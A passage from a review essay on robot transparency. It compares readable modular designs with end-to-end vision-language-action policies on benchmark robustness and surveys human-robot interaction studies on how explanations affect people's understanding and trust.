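There is separate evidence that such policies rely too much on familiar positions. The researchers cite tests in which π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98 percent to 8–38 percent when other researchers moved the objects in simulation. They have not settled whether the policy uses fixed positions in the room or positions relative to other things in the scene. They suggest shifting the whole simulated scene at once to find out, but did not try it.

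The same study found information that an engineer can read but that often doesn't govern the action. A simple classifier used the policy's late-layer activations to identify the type of instruction with more than 99 percent accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. The instruction mattered most when the scene left the goal open. An empty instruction reduced success from 92.6 to 5.8 percent where one scene allowed several goals, and from 91.0 to 31.6 percent where the objects strongly hinted at what to do.

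Steering can still work. Grant and colleagues also replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and made a small change early in the part of π0.5 that processes images and language. The robot then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 of 150 after a random change of the same size. Similar edits worked on four of the five VLAs they tested. An engineer who wants to change the robot's goal therefore has a better chance by editing the layers that select the goal than by editing those that have already turned it into a motion. However, the researchers derived each edit from runs with the correct instruction in the same scene, and they did not test whether it could override a conflicting instruction.

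### Whether a modular robot passes

The architecture alone is sometimes enough for an engineer to settle part of whether the readable part governs the action. The readable part cannot govern the motors if no path leads from it to them, as with the predicted concepts in *HiMaCon*. In a true concept bottleneck, every path to the decision runs through the readable part, so that part must govern the decision, though leakage can still make its name misleading. A reasoning trace is harder to judge because information from the image can reach the motors both through the text and by paths that bypass it.

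A BDI agent or a behaviour tree chooses each command by consulting its plan, so the readable part governs that choice. But other parts of the robot turn the command into movement. Suppose the planner sends the coffee robot to the kitchen and a child steps in front of it. A collision layer stops the wheels. If the engineer changes the destination to the dining room and runs the same moment again, the robot still doesn't move. At that moment the collision layer governs the action, so an explanation that cites only the plan would be wrong.

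This isn't rare. In Gat's robot Alfred, the lowest layer handled retreats from obstacles, and Brooks designed the layers in his robots to override one another. The layer in control is often readable too, so the engineer can test it the same way, for instance by removing the child from the collision layer's input. But she first has to know which layer's command reached the motors, and the robot may not have recorded that.

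A learned skill under a readable plan is a greater problem. When a behaviour tree runs the step "pick up the full mug", the tree starts the grasp, but a learned policy may determine which object the robot picks up. The nearest evidence is the case of the soup and the cream cheese, though that plan was written by a VLA for itself, not by a modular robot. If a modular robot's skill is also sensitive to position, the gripper might close on the spot where mugs usually stand. Unless the skill checks what it is holding, the log would then show a correct plan and a completed grasp even if the robot had picked up the wrong object.

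A modular robot makes the test easier to run. The engineer can take the recorded messages from the failed errand, add a mug to the detector's list, and send the edited list to the planner with the motors disconnected. If the planner now orders a grasp, the missing entry was the reason it didn't before. She can do this at her desk and repeat it for any other message between modules. She still needs a good simulator or the robot itself to find out whether the arm would then have picked up the mug.

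## What readable structure costs in performance

Engineers can look for faults in a robot by editing the list of objects that its detector passes to its planner. But that list is also the planner's only information about the robot's surroundings. If it leaves out something that matters, the robot may succeed less often at a task such as fetching coffee than one whose motions depend directly on the camera image. Builders who favour large learned policies expect this loss to be serious, while some advocates of readable parts doubt that it exists.

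### What a list of objects leaves out

The case for a loss rests on an inequality from information theory. Let X be the camera image, C the list that a detector computes from it, and A the right action. The detector has no other source of information about the scene, so

I(C; A) ≤ I(X; A)

where I is again mutual information. At best, the list preserves everything the image shows about the right action. A list of classes, positions and angles omits how full the mug is and whether its handle is wet. Its designers also chose the classes. If they provided only "mug" and "glass", the detector has to mislabel a thermos flask or leave it out, and no further training of the planner will bring the flask back.

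However, the inequality limits only the best possible policy. A real policy learns from a finite number of examples, and much of what an image contains can mislead it. If the mugs in training always stood in front of the same tiles, the policy may learn to reach for the tiles. A planner that receives only positions can't make this mistake, because new tiles affect it only if they make the detector report a wrong position. The planner still acts on a wrong position, but builders can measure the detector's errors without moving the arm, and they can test the arm with positions they know to be right.

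### Rudin's doubts about the trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without evidence. On well-prepared tabular data with meaningful columns, she wrote, simple and complicated models often perform about equally well. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict whether a defendant will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret. Rudin added that analysts who can read a model notice its mistakes and fix the data, so readability can raise accuracy over the course of a project.

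Rudin's argument applies best to choosing a robot's next skill, the step between perception and motor control. Once the robot has a table of facts, such as "mug on the counter" and "gripper empty", this choice is much like the problems she studied, and Wen and colleagues got their best completion rates from a decision tree over named concepts. But somebody has to train a network to turn a camera's grid of brightness values into those facts, and evidence from tables with ready-made columns like age doesn't show how much is lost in that step. It also has little bearing on motor control, where the output is dozens of joint positions a second.

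She also reasoned that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. Robot policies often score about the same on standard tests too, but they can behave very differently when someone moves the furniture. A readable policy that matches an opaque one on a standard test may therefore perform better or worse than it in a kitchen.

### Sixty searches in six homes

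Some of the earliest direct comparisons came from navigation. *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021), a thesis, argues for modular learning, in which networks learn each module's job but the robot keeps an explicit map. The thesis found that running an ordinary planning algorithm on the map was much more effective than using rewards to train a network to plan. Classical navigation also beat end-to-end learning on some long routes when the robot had a depth sensor.

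*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet et al., 2022) tested three kinds of robot software on finding a given kind of object in an unfamiliar home. The classical version explored using hand-written rules. The modular version marked detected objects on a map, and a neural network used the map to choose where to look next. The end-to-end version turned camera images directly into movements. The researchers ran 1,093 searches in 20 simulated homes, then 60 searches per version in six real homes, which took 45 hours of robot time.

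| Design | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular learning | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The readable map did not reduce performance in simulation, and it greatly improved performance in real homes. Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end policy's drop in performance in real homes to the difference between simulated and real images. A map of detected objects looks much the same in both settings, so the network that used it had less to adjust to.

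The gap between the classical and modular versions in real homes is six searches, which could be luck. The 23 percent is too large a drop to be luck, but it mainly reflects the policy's training on simulated images alone. Current VLAs learn from recordings of real robots, so they don't face the same jump from simulation to the real world.

### Moving the objects

VLAs also have trouble with unfamiliar scenes. They are usually tested on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Recent policies complete well over 90 percent of its standard tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) keeps the scenes but changes one thing at a time, such as the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. Policies that had scored above 90 percent nearly collapsed when objects were in new positions or the task changed slightly. In one group of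 tasks with moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time. The tests by Grant and colleagues, in which an arm kept returning to an object's old position, suggest one way this can happen.

An average score can hide complete failure on some kinds of test. OpenVLA scores 52 percent overall on LIBERO-PRO but zero on every test with moved objects or a changed task. A policy that repeats the motions it learned in training will still succeed if only the colours or the wording have changed.

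*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot policies while varying seven factors, including the camera's position, the lighting and the layout. In one example, the instruction refers to a "dark-colored dish" and the policy moves toward the cookies instead. Scores on this test have since risen. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 82.1 percent success with altered layouts and 69.7 percent with a moved camera. Its policy describes each motion relative to a frame of reference derived from the current image, instead of in fixed room coordinates. This method adds no list of named objects, so engineers can evidently make a policy less sensitive to changes in layout and camera position while it remains opaque.

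*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each of its disturbances at three levels of severity. A version of GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, succeeded in 63, 46 and 29 percent of runs as the camera shifted further from its usual place. Rewording the instruction made almost no difference. The model was also sensitive to errors in the measured position of the robot's hand, even though any engineer can read that measurement. Success fell from 59.5 percent with the mildest errors to 16.5 percent with the most severe.

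### An object list as the input

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) puts a readable interface inside a VLA. A detector turns the main camera image into a list of objects, each with a class, position, angle and confidence score. The action network receives this list along with an unnamed code for the gripper camera's view, a single vector summarising the main image, another summarising the instruction, and the robot's pose. The system has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5.

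Both policies were run through the same simulated tests, in which the target object was moved by set distances along two directions on the table, with 200 runs for each distance.

| Object moved by | RageVLA, first direction | π0.5, first direction | RageVLA, second direction | π0.5, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 96.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 98% | 91% | 99.5% | 92% |
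| 14 cm | 88% | 59.5% | 94% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 39.5% | 83.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 86.5% | 10.5% | 49.5% | 7% |

RageVLA scores 3.5 points lower in the familiar layout but far higher once the object has moved, so the standard score is a poor measure of how much readability reduces performance. At 28 centimetres in the second direction, one task in ten is impossible because the test files move the basket off the table.

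The list also passes the causal test. When Singh and Kanjilal gave each object in the list another object's position and left the camera images unchanged, success in the familiar layout fell from 96.5 to 21.5 percent. They could also check the detector alone, and it found 99.5 percent of objects in unfamiliar layouts, with a median position error under 3 millimetres. This suggests that many of the remaining failures start in the action network.

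RageVLA did much worse than π0.5 on a set of long LIBERO-PRO tasks in which the objects' appearance was changed, succeeding in 45 percent of runs compared with 92 percent. Singh and Kanjilal attribute the gap to their training data, which never varied colours or textures. RageVLA's detector may also contribute, because it recognises only fixed classes and the action network depends heavily on its output.

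It is hard to tell how much the list contributed to RageVLA's gains, because RageVLA and π0.5 learned from different data. Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 demonstrations for RageVLA with objects and furniture in new places, about twenty times LIBERO's original 6,500, while π0.5 learned from the originals. They acknowledge that they did not measure the effects of the data and the interface separately.

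In one test, on layouts where objects had swapped places, π0.5 succeeded in 19.5 percent of runs and RageVLA in 96.5 percent. When the list was withheld from RageVLA, it still succeeded in 69 percent. A network trained without the list from the start would probably do better than that, because it would have learned to rely on its other inputs. By this rough estimate, the list probably accounts for less than half of the gain, and the varied data for much of the rest.

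*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also suggests that naming a skill and an object isn't enough to ensure that a robot can adjust its movements to where the object is. Its policy receives the names as short strings, which a planner extracts from the instruction. On LIBERO-Plus, it scored 88.6 percent with reworded instructions, the best of the policies compared, because the rewording never reached the part that moves the arm. But that part still adapted poorly to object placements outside its training data.

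Readable structure can also add delay and expense rather than reduce success. Singh and Kanjilal discuss ASPIRE, a system in which a large language model writes a program for each task and debugs it on practice layouts. Its reported success rate with its strongest language model is close to 100% on LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes, though on its own layouts and with extra sensor data. In one comparison, the two most successful models needed roughly an hour and 12 to 18 dollars per task. A factory might accept that once for a job it repeats all year, but someone asking a home robot for coffee wouldn't want to wait an hour. RageVLA avoids the wait, but its builders took every object label from the simulator and would need another source in a real kitchen.

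### Google's robots at work

Large learned policies now do some jobs outside the laboratory. In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced a VLA that controls a whole humanoid (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The company's own charts, reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, show uneven results. The humanoid Apollo succeeded in 76.3 percent of attempts to pick things up from a shelf and 45.7 percent from the floor. With a five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but screwed one in in only 36 percent. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* points out that screwing a bulb in requires the hand to stay aligned while it applies torque. Making the robot's plan more or less readable would not help with that.

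Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. Apollo 2 robots running it took metal brackets out of bins at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, and arranged them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. Google DeepMind reports a 96 percent success rate. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) traces the figure to a post by Parada on the company's blog, which describes the work as a pilot test. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, does not include the figure.

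The press accounts don't define a success. If the 96 percent applies to each bracket, a tray holds ten, and the errors are independent, then

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

and about a third of the trays would contain a mistake unless the robot corrected it. If it applies to whole trays, the robot is much more reliable. UA.News reports Parada's view that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many. A company that needs only one job done may therefore have reasons to choose a narrower robot that have nothing to do with readability.

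The result also does not show that a robot does better without readable links between its models. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), a reasoning model kept track of the workflow while an action model controlled the arms and hands. Gemini Robotics 1.5 divided the work the same way, and its two models were linked by ordinary language. The new version also reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts, to avoid hazards. Infobae reports that, by Google's measurements, safe completion of tasks rose by 33 percent near obstacles and 43 percent near people.

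### Words or vectors between two models

Builders who split the work between a reasoning model and an action model have to choose what one sends to the other. If it is a sentence, a person can read and edit it, but a network takes time to write it (about five seconds per step in the policy that Duan and colleagues sped up).

The robotics company Figure took a different approach with Helix, a system for humanoid robots that it announced in 2025. A large vision-language model updates its output 7 to 9 times a second and passes a single vector to a much smaller network, which issues 200 motor commands a second, so each vector serves about 25 commands. An engineer can record the vector, but its numbers have no labels. Figure trained the two networks together, so the vector contains whatever helped the motion during training, which people may have no words for.

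Text may also contain too little detail. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that a step such as "pick up the mug" stays the same while the arm makes many different movements, so it gives little guidance about the next one. Words are also poor at conveying exact shapes and forces. Their policy computes a set of vectors, which they call continuous thoughts, and uses them to produce its motions. Training minimises

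L = L(motion) + L(format) + λL(reuse)

The first term penalises wrong motions, and the second keeps the vectors in a common format. The third, weighted by λ, requires a slowly updated copy of the policy to predict the right motions from the same vectors. The researchers call the vectors verifiable because this second network can check them. The woman on the sofa could not, because the policy doesn't translate them into text.

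The next table gives average success rates on LIBERO-PRO's two hardest kinds of test. The first two rows come from Wu, Matsushima and Ota, and the last from Singh and Kanjilal.

| Policy | Link to the action part | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Internal activations | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Continuous Reasoning | Adds unnamed vectors | 39.3% | 37.1% |
| RageVLA | Named object list, plus unnamed summaries | 59% | 52% |

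π0.5 scores only 1 percent on changed tasks on LIBERO-PRO's public leaderboard. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's usual software takes the instruction from a file name that doesn't change with the task, so a policy may be following the old instruction. They cite an independent rerun with the new instruction, in which π0.5 scored 26 percent. That is close to the figure in the table, so the table's rows are probably roughly comparable.

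Vectors also did well on physical robots, where Wu, Matsushima and Ota report average subtask success 40.4 percent higher than π0.5's on one robot and 26.3 percent higher on another. But these tests compare complete policies, so they don't show how the same policy would have done with sentences in place of the vectors. RageVLA's higher scores show that a policy that uses named objects can still cope when objects are moved, though it had far more varied demonstrations to learn from.

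### Changing only the interface

To measure how much readability reduces performance, researchers would need to train several policies on the same demonstrations, with the same camera network and the same action network, and change only what passes between the two. Comparing the full image features with an unnamed vector the size of the object list would show how much performance is lost to compression. Comparing that vector with the list itself would show how much is lost by using named entries. Adding an unnamed vector alongside the list would show how much useful information the named entries omit. The tests would need to include moved objects, and also objects that fit none of the list's classes, because the policy that relies on the list should do worst on those.

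None of the robot comparisons above isolates the effect of replacing an unreadable channel with a readable one. Gervet and colleagues compared whole systems. Google DeepMind came closer when it ran one action model with its thinking on and off, but the image influenced the motor commands in both cases, so the result shows the effect of adding readable text, not of replacing other input with it. Concept bottleneck models can lose considerable performance when builders remove the unnamed channel that runs alongside the named concepts, so a robot restricted to named concepts might well perform worse too.

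Singh and Kanjilal already have most of what they need for the experiment. They could train π0.5 on their rearranged demonstrations to find out how much of its weakness comes from its data. They could also train their own action network on those demonstrations twice more, once without the object list and once with an unnamed vector of the same size in its place.

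## Whether explanations help the people around a robot

Even if readable parts make a robot perform somewhat worse, it may still be better to live with, provided people can use what they read. Researchers have tested this by showing people a robot's plan, words or gestures and measuring the effects, though they don't all measure the same ones.

Suppose the robot tells the woman on the sofa that it found no mug on the counter. She understands the robot if she knows why it came back. She can predict its behavior if she can say what it will do tomorrow when the mug is behind the kettle. She trusts it if she believes it will manage the errand. She relies on it appropriately if she sends it on errands it can manage and does the others herself. An explanation can increase one of these while reducing another. For example, learning that the robot often misses black mugs will help her predict what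 it does but lower her trust in it.

### When people want an explanation

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 participants watched 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or facing tasks they couldn't do, then rated how the robot should respond. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot simply succeeded. Other responses, such as apologizing or asking for help, suited far fewer situations.

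People also want explanations for actions that surprise them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* reports that the more a kitchen robot's actions surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. They preferred short accounts that gave the robot's intention and the circumstances that mattered. This suggests that a robot could decide when to explain itself by estimating what will surprise its owner. If it overlooked a mug and she didn't get the coffee she expected, it might then offer an account, even though a robot that explains only failed steps would stay silent.

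The program in that study takes the intention from a BDI agent's goal hierarchy. The builder of an end-to-end policy would have to get the intention from another source, such as a subtask that the policy outputs. But these results only show which explanations people want, and those explanations may not help them.

### A live display of the robot's plan

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether people understand a robot better if they can watch it choose its actions. Their robot, R5, is a small tracked machine that searches a pen for people. It follows a written plan with six drives in order of priority, including Sleep, Detect Human and Roam. When its heat sensor detects a possible person in front of it, the robot moves about and flashes coloured lights to make the person move and trigger the sensor again. The planner reports each part of the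 plan as it runs, and a screen highlights the active parts.

In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of R5 online. In another, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol. About half the participants in each experiment also saw the display. Participants wrote down what they thought the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who didn't know who had seen the display scored the answers from 0 to 6.

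| | Online, no display | Online, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

In both experiments the display raised accuracy by about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary), which is a large effect. But in the online experiment, the display hardly changed the share of people who said they understood the robot's objective. Most of those without the display thought they understood it, though they earned less than a third of the points on average. Asking people whether they understand a robot is therefore a poor way to measure their understanding.

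Many people who saw the display still overestimated the robot. One participant with a technical degree thought it might be making a three-dimensional map and preparing to throw something into a bucket. Some of the improvement may have come from reading the labels, since "Detect Human" nearly reveals the robot's purpose.

The result favours decision-making systems that people can read, because the screen showed the parts of the plan that selected the robot's actions. A behaviour tree or the subtasks that π0.5 generates could drive a similar display, though the subtasks would explain less of the robot's movement.

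A robot can also speak its plan. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers found that observers understood a robot better when it announced its choice of behaviour, and that the improvement was about as large as with the display. But in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people who shared control with a robot said that visual feedback helped them understand its plan better than sound did, and that they trusted the robot more when the feedback was visual. These results are compatible because the first study measured how much people understood, while the second asked how much they felt a format had helped. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, by Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), the 24 participants preferred speech to visual and non-verbal cues for its similarity to humans.

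### A robot that opens medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison of different forms of explanation. In the study, a robot learned from human demonstrations to open bottles with safety caps. It combined two components to choose its next action. A symbolic planner predicted the next action from the sequence so far, such as a push followed by a twist. A neural network, the haptic model, predicted it from the forces on the gripper.

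The researchers divided 150 people into five groups of 30. Each person watched the robot succeed once and fail once at opening a bottle. One group saw only the video. Three groups also saw the planner's steps, the gripper forces as colours, or both, in real time. After each video, the last group read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without explanation and predicted each of the robot's next actions, choosing from eight options.

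| Explanation | Trust rating | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Planner's steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Planner's steps only | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces only | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Compared with no explanation, the combined panel raised trust by about 0.6 standard deviations and prediction accuracy by about 0.85. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction as a second measure of trust because they presume that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. The written summary is a counterexample, since it improved prediction by 11 points but did not raise trust.

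Their main conclusion is that the explanations that best foster trust need not come from the components that contribute most to the task. The data support this only weakly. The combined system opened bottles significantly more often than either component alone, and the panel showing both also had the highest trust rating, so the conclusion depends on comparing the components with each other. Their overall success rates did not differ significantly, although the haptic model did better on the bottle with the most complex lock. Trust was 6.2 points higher with the planner's steps than with the forces, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six if there were no real difference. The planner's steps earned significantly more trust than the baseline and the forces did not, but this does not establish that people trusted the robot more with the steps than with the forces.

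The study does support the more modest claim that people benefit from seeing a readable plan, which is encouraging for builders who put a plan in the decision maker or between learned parts. The result for the forces suggests that showing people a network's internal numbers is unlikely to help them unless someone also puts the numbers into words. This matters for those who want to explain a large policy by reading its internals. Defenders of attached explainers can point to the summary, which improved prediction even though people read it only after the robot had finished. The summaries differed from the planner's steps in timing and detail, so the study can't show which difference mattered for trust.

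It is also unclear whether the rise in trust was an improvement. Everyone had seen the robot succeed once and fail once. One would have to compare both ratings with how often the robot opens that bottle to tell whether 82.6 was better than 71.7.

### Teaching people how the robot is built

A builder can teach people how the robot works in general instead of explaining single actions. In *Why robots should be technical* (2020), Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues argue that human-like design may please users but make it harder for them to anticipate what a robot can do. For example, people may assume that a robot with a face sees what they see. In an online study, Hindemith and colleagues found that telling people about technical concepts behind a robot could improve their understanding of how it works.

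The coffee robot's owner might find it useful to know that a detector lists the objects it finds and the planner uses only the objects on that list. She might then put the black mug on a white tray instead of repeating her request. *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2021) presents FAMILIAR, an architecture designed for this purpose, which makes a robot's behaviour and decisions transparent to its users.

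*What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) proposes explaining only the parts of the architecture that a user has misunderstood, because users won't spend much time training a robot. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) report that giving people feedback based on the robot's intentions as they taught it improved their teaching and reduced their misconceptions about how it learns.

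This kind of teaching is easier when the robot has modules with distinct jobs, whether or not people can read what happens inside them. Knowing that a single network turns images into motions doesn't help the owner decide where to put the mug.

### A robot that reports its needs

Companion robots often act without being asked, so people have more questions about their behavior. In *Towards Self-Explaining Social Robots*, Stange, Buschmeier and colleagues describe an architecture for a robot with internal needs, such as social contact and rest. These needs change with events and with the robot's own actions. A decision engine selects a strategy to satisfy the most pressing needs, and an action planner works out the steps.

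A robot can use any of the stages to explain its behavior. If it drives toward a woman on a couch and she asks why, it can name what it perceived ("Because I saw you sitting there"), its action ("I am moving closer to you"), its strategy ("I wanted to get in contact with you") or its need ("I was lonely"). The best answer depends on what the listener already knows. If the robot were driving to the balcony to recharge in the sun, an answer that named only its need for energy would confuse someone who didn't know it could use solar power.

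Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, built self-explanation into Pepper, a humanoid robot. When the decision engine selects a strategy, it sends a snapshot of the robot's needs to an explanation engine. A program then fills in a template, such as "I wanted to [strategy], because my need for [need] was high." These explanations use the information that led to the choice, so they can be faithful to it.

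In the evaluation, 11 people each spent about seven minutes with the robot and tried to find out what it was doing and why. They asked for an explanation 29 times, and the robot recognized 16 of those requests. It answered nine of them by saying it had no current action or strategy, and the other seven by explaining something it was doing. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the explanations 5.27 for being understandable, but only 4.0, the midpoint, for helping them understand why the robot behaved as it did.

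The requests that got an empty answer were often about the robot driving away from the person. The dialogue program had triggered that movement without going through the decision engine, so the movement was missing from the robot's model of itself. Alfred's retreats from obstacles were missing from its sequencer for a similar reason. A readable decision maker can explain only what it decides. An attached explainer that read the dialogue program's commands could have explained the movement.

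Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness slightly above the midpoint, but nobody met a version without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations contributed to the rating.

An answer such as "I was lonely" refers to a number that did influence the robot's choice, but a listener may take it as a report of a feeling, or may not believe it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch showed that people found it implausible when a robot justified a generous offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends, but not when a human gave the same reason.

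### Reading the goal from the movement

A robot can also make its purpose visible in how it moves. Motion is legible if an observer can work out the goal early. Suppose a white mug stands on the left of the counter and a black one on the right, and the woman thinks the robot is equally likely to want either. As the arm begins to move, she can judge how well its path fits each goal:

P(left | path) = P(path | left) / (P(path | left) + P(path | right))

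If the arm starts straight down the middle, the path fits both mugs equally well, and the probability that the robot is reaching for the white mug stays at 0.5. If the arm swings out to the left, and that path is four times as likely when the goal is the white mug as when it is the black one, the probability rises to 0.8. She then has time to say she wanted the black one. The wider path may take slightly longer, but the robot doesn't have to speak.

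*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes a good way to test such signals. Participants watch ten short videos of a moving robot and choose what it will do next, such as turning left or letting a pedestrian go first. They also rate their confidence and how far they would trust the robot to move safely around people. Because these answers are separate, researchers can detect when a signal makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

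Belkaid, in *Explanation through behavior*, wants to make this a principle of design, so that a robot's outward behaviour gives people insight into its internal processes. In many experiments, a person controls the robot's gestures remotely or a programmer scripts them, so they reveal nothing about how the robot works. Belkaid would have the architecture generate them from its own internal signals. One proposal he cites uses the error that drives reinforcement learning:

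δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, V is the future reward it expects from a situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A positive δ means things are going better than the robot predicted, which it would express as joy, and a negative δ would produce distress. Suppose the coffee robot enters the kitchen with V at 0.8, sees an empty counter, and reduces V to 0.2. With no reward yet and γ at 1, δ is −0.6, and the robot might lower its head.

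The gesture would accurately show that the robot's expectations had fallen, but it would look the same whether the counter was empty or the robot had overlooked a mug. This approach doesn't require a written plan, so it could suit a large learned policy that comes with an estimate of V. Builders of any of the four kinds of robot can use legible motion, but it shows only which mug the robot is reaching for, not why.

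People also misread robots' signals, as Belkaid acknowledges. In one of his studies, people played a strategy game against a humanoid robot that either met their gaze or looked away. The robot's gaze had nothing to do with the game, but it affected how quickly people made their choices.

Gestures may not satisfy people after a robot fails. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head, and participants wanted an explanation in all six versions. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed, so the gesture apparently made an inability look like a refusal.

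### Explanations that add work or misplaced trust

Adding to an explanation can make it less helpful. Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested automatically generated explanations on people who interacted with a robot outside the laboratory, then asked them to predict its behaviour in hypothetical situations. Explanations helped, but adding counterfactual statements about what would have changed the robot's decision seemed to burden people enough to cancel the benefit. This is a problem for attached explainers that use counterfactuals, even though they can be very accurate about causes. "I didn't find a mug" may help the woman on the sofa more than a counterfactual explanation would.

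A robot's explanations may fail to improve people's understanding or decisions, according to *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), which cites work by Yuan and others. In *Influence of different explanation types on robot-related human factors* (2024), people gave high ratings to explanations of a robot's navigation that cited a constraint on the robot, but apologetic explanations did badly on every measure.

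*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot during construction-style tasks. Success quickly raised trust, failure sharply lowered it, and apologies restored only part of what was lost. Participants who were pessimistic about robots cared more about seeing the robot correct its mistake. A robot that keeps failing will probably not regain people's trust through words alone, whatever its design.

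A more serious danger is that people will trust a faulty robot. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants took turns with a robot to search for clues, then solved puzzles after hearing the answers it recommended. The researcher warned them that the robot might make mistakes, and nobody told them which answers were right. The paper's subtitle summarizes the result: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". The robot's attentiveness apparently led participants to trust it more than its competence justified. Attentiveness isn't an explanation, but it is the kind of communicative behaviour that Belkaid wants robots to show.

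Explanations could make a person trust a robot more without helping her tell when it is wrong. Suppose a robot is right about what is on the counter on 80 errands out of 100, and its owner believes 80 percent of its correct reports and 80 percent of its false ones. She accepts 64 correct reports and 16 false ones. If the robot starts giving fluent explanations and she believes 95 percent of both kinds, she accepts 76 correct reports and 19 false ones. If the explanations included a picture of the counter, she might accept the same 76 correct reports but only 4 false ones.

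The risk of misleading people is greatest when an explanation is fluent but only loosely connected to the robot's decision. A reasoning trace can have this problem, and so can the answers a language model gives from a robot's logs. A BDI agent can also mislead its owner by confidently reporting a false belief.

A questionnaire alone won't show whether people rely on a robot when they should. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust scale with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people rely on the robot or comply with it. Researchers would also need to count reliance and compliance separately for when the robot is right and when it is wrong. Recent work still often depends on ratings. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated 14 statements about trust and seven about the explanations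 after each trial. These ratings can show whether participants felt informed, but not whether they would notice a false explanation.

A robot's record of successes and failures may be more useful than its explanations for deciding when to rely on it. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) reports an online study in which 101 people saw a task and information about how well a robot performs. Before seeing the robot's attempt, they rated their confidence that it would succeed, whether they would trust the robot to do the task alone, and whether they had enough information to judge. Builders can supply a success record even for a policy that nobody can interpret. If the coffee robot finds white mugs on 98 percent of errands and black ones on 40 percent, its owner can decide to leave out a white mug without knowing how the network works.

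## What transparency by design would require

Transparency by design means that a robot's builders decide what it will record before they build it, write those decisions down as requirements, and test the robot against them as they would test its brakes. For example, an owner can look up how often her robot finds black mugs only if the manufacturer decided to count errands by mug colour.

### Nine principles and a method

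In *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues modelled transparency by design on privacy by design, which began in the 1990s as a set of broad principles and later entered EU data protection law. They propose nine principles. While designing a system, developers should plan for transparency from the start, consider the whole decision process, and suit the information to its audience. Once the system is in use, they should explain what data it processes, the criteria it uses to make decisions, and its risks. The organisation that runs it should also let outsiders audit it, answer their queries and publish regular reports.

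Felzmann and colleagues had automated decisions such as content moderation in mind, and they acknowledge that their framework offers no technical tools. The principle about audiences does not define what counts as a failure, so an engineer could not use it to determine that a robot had failed.

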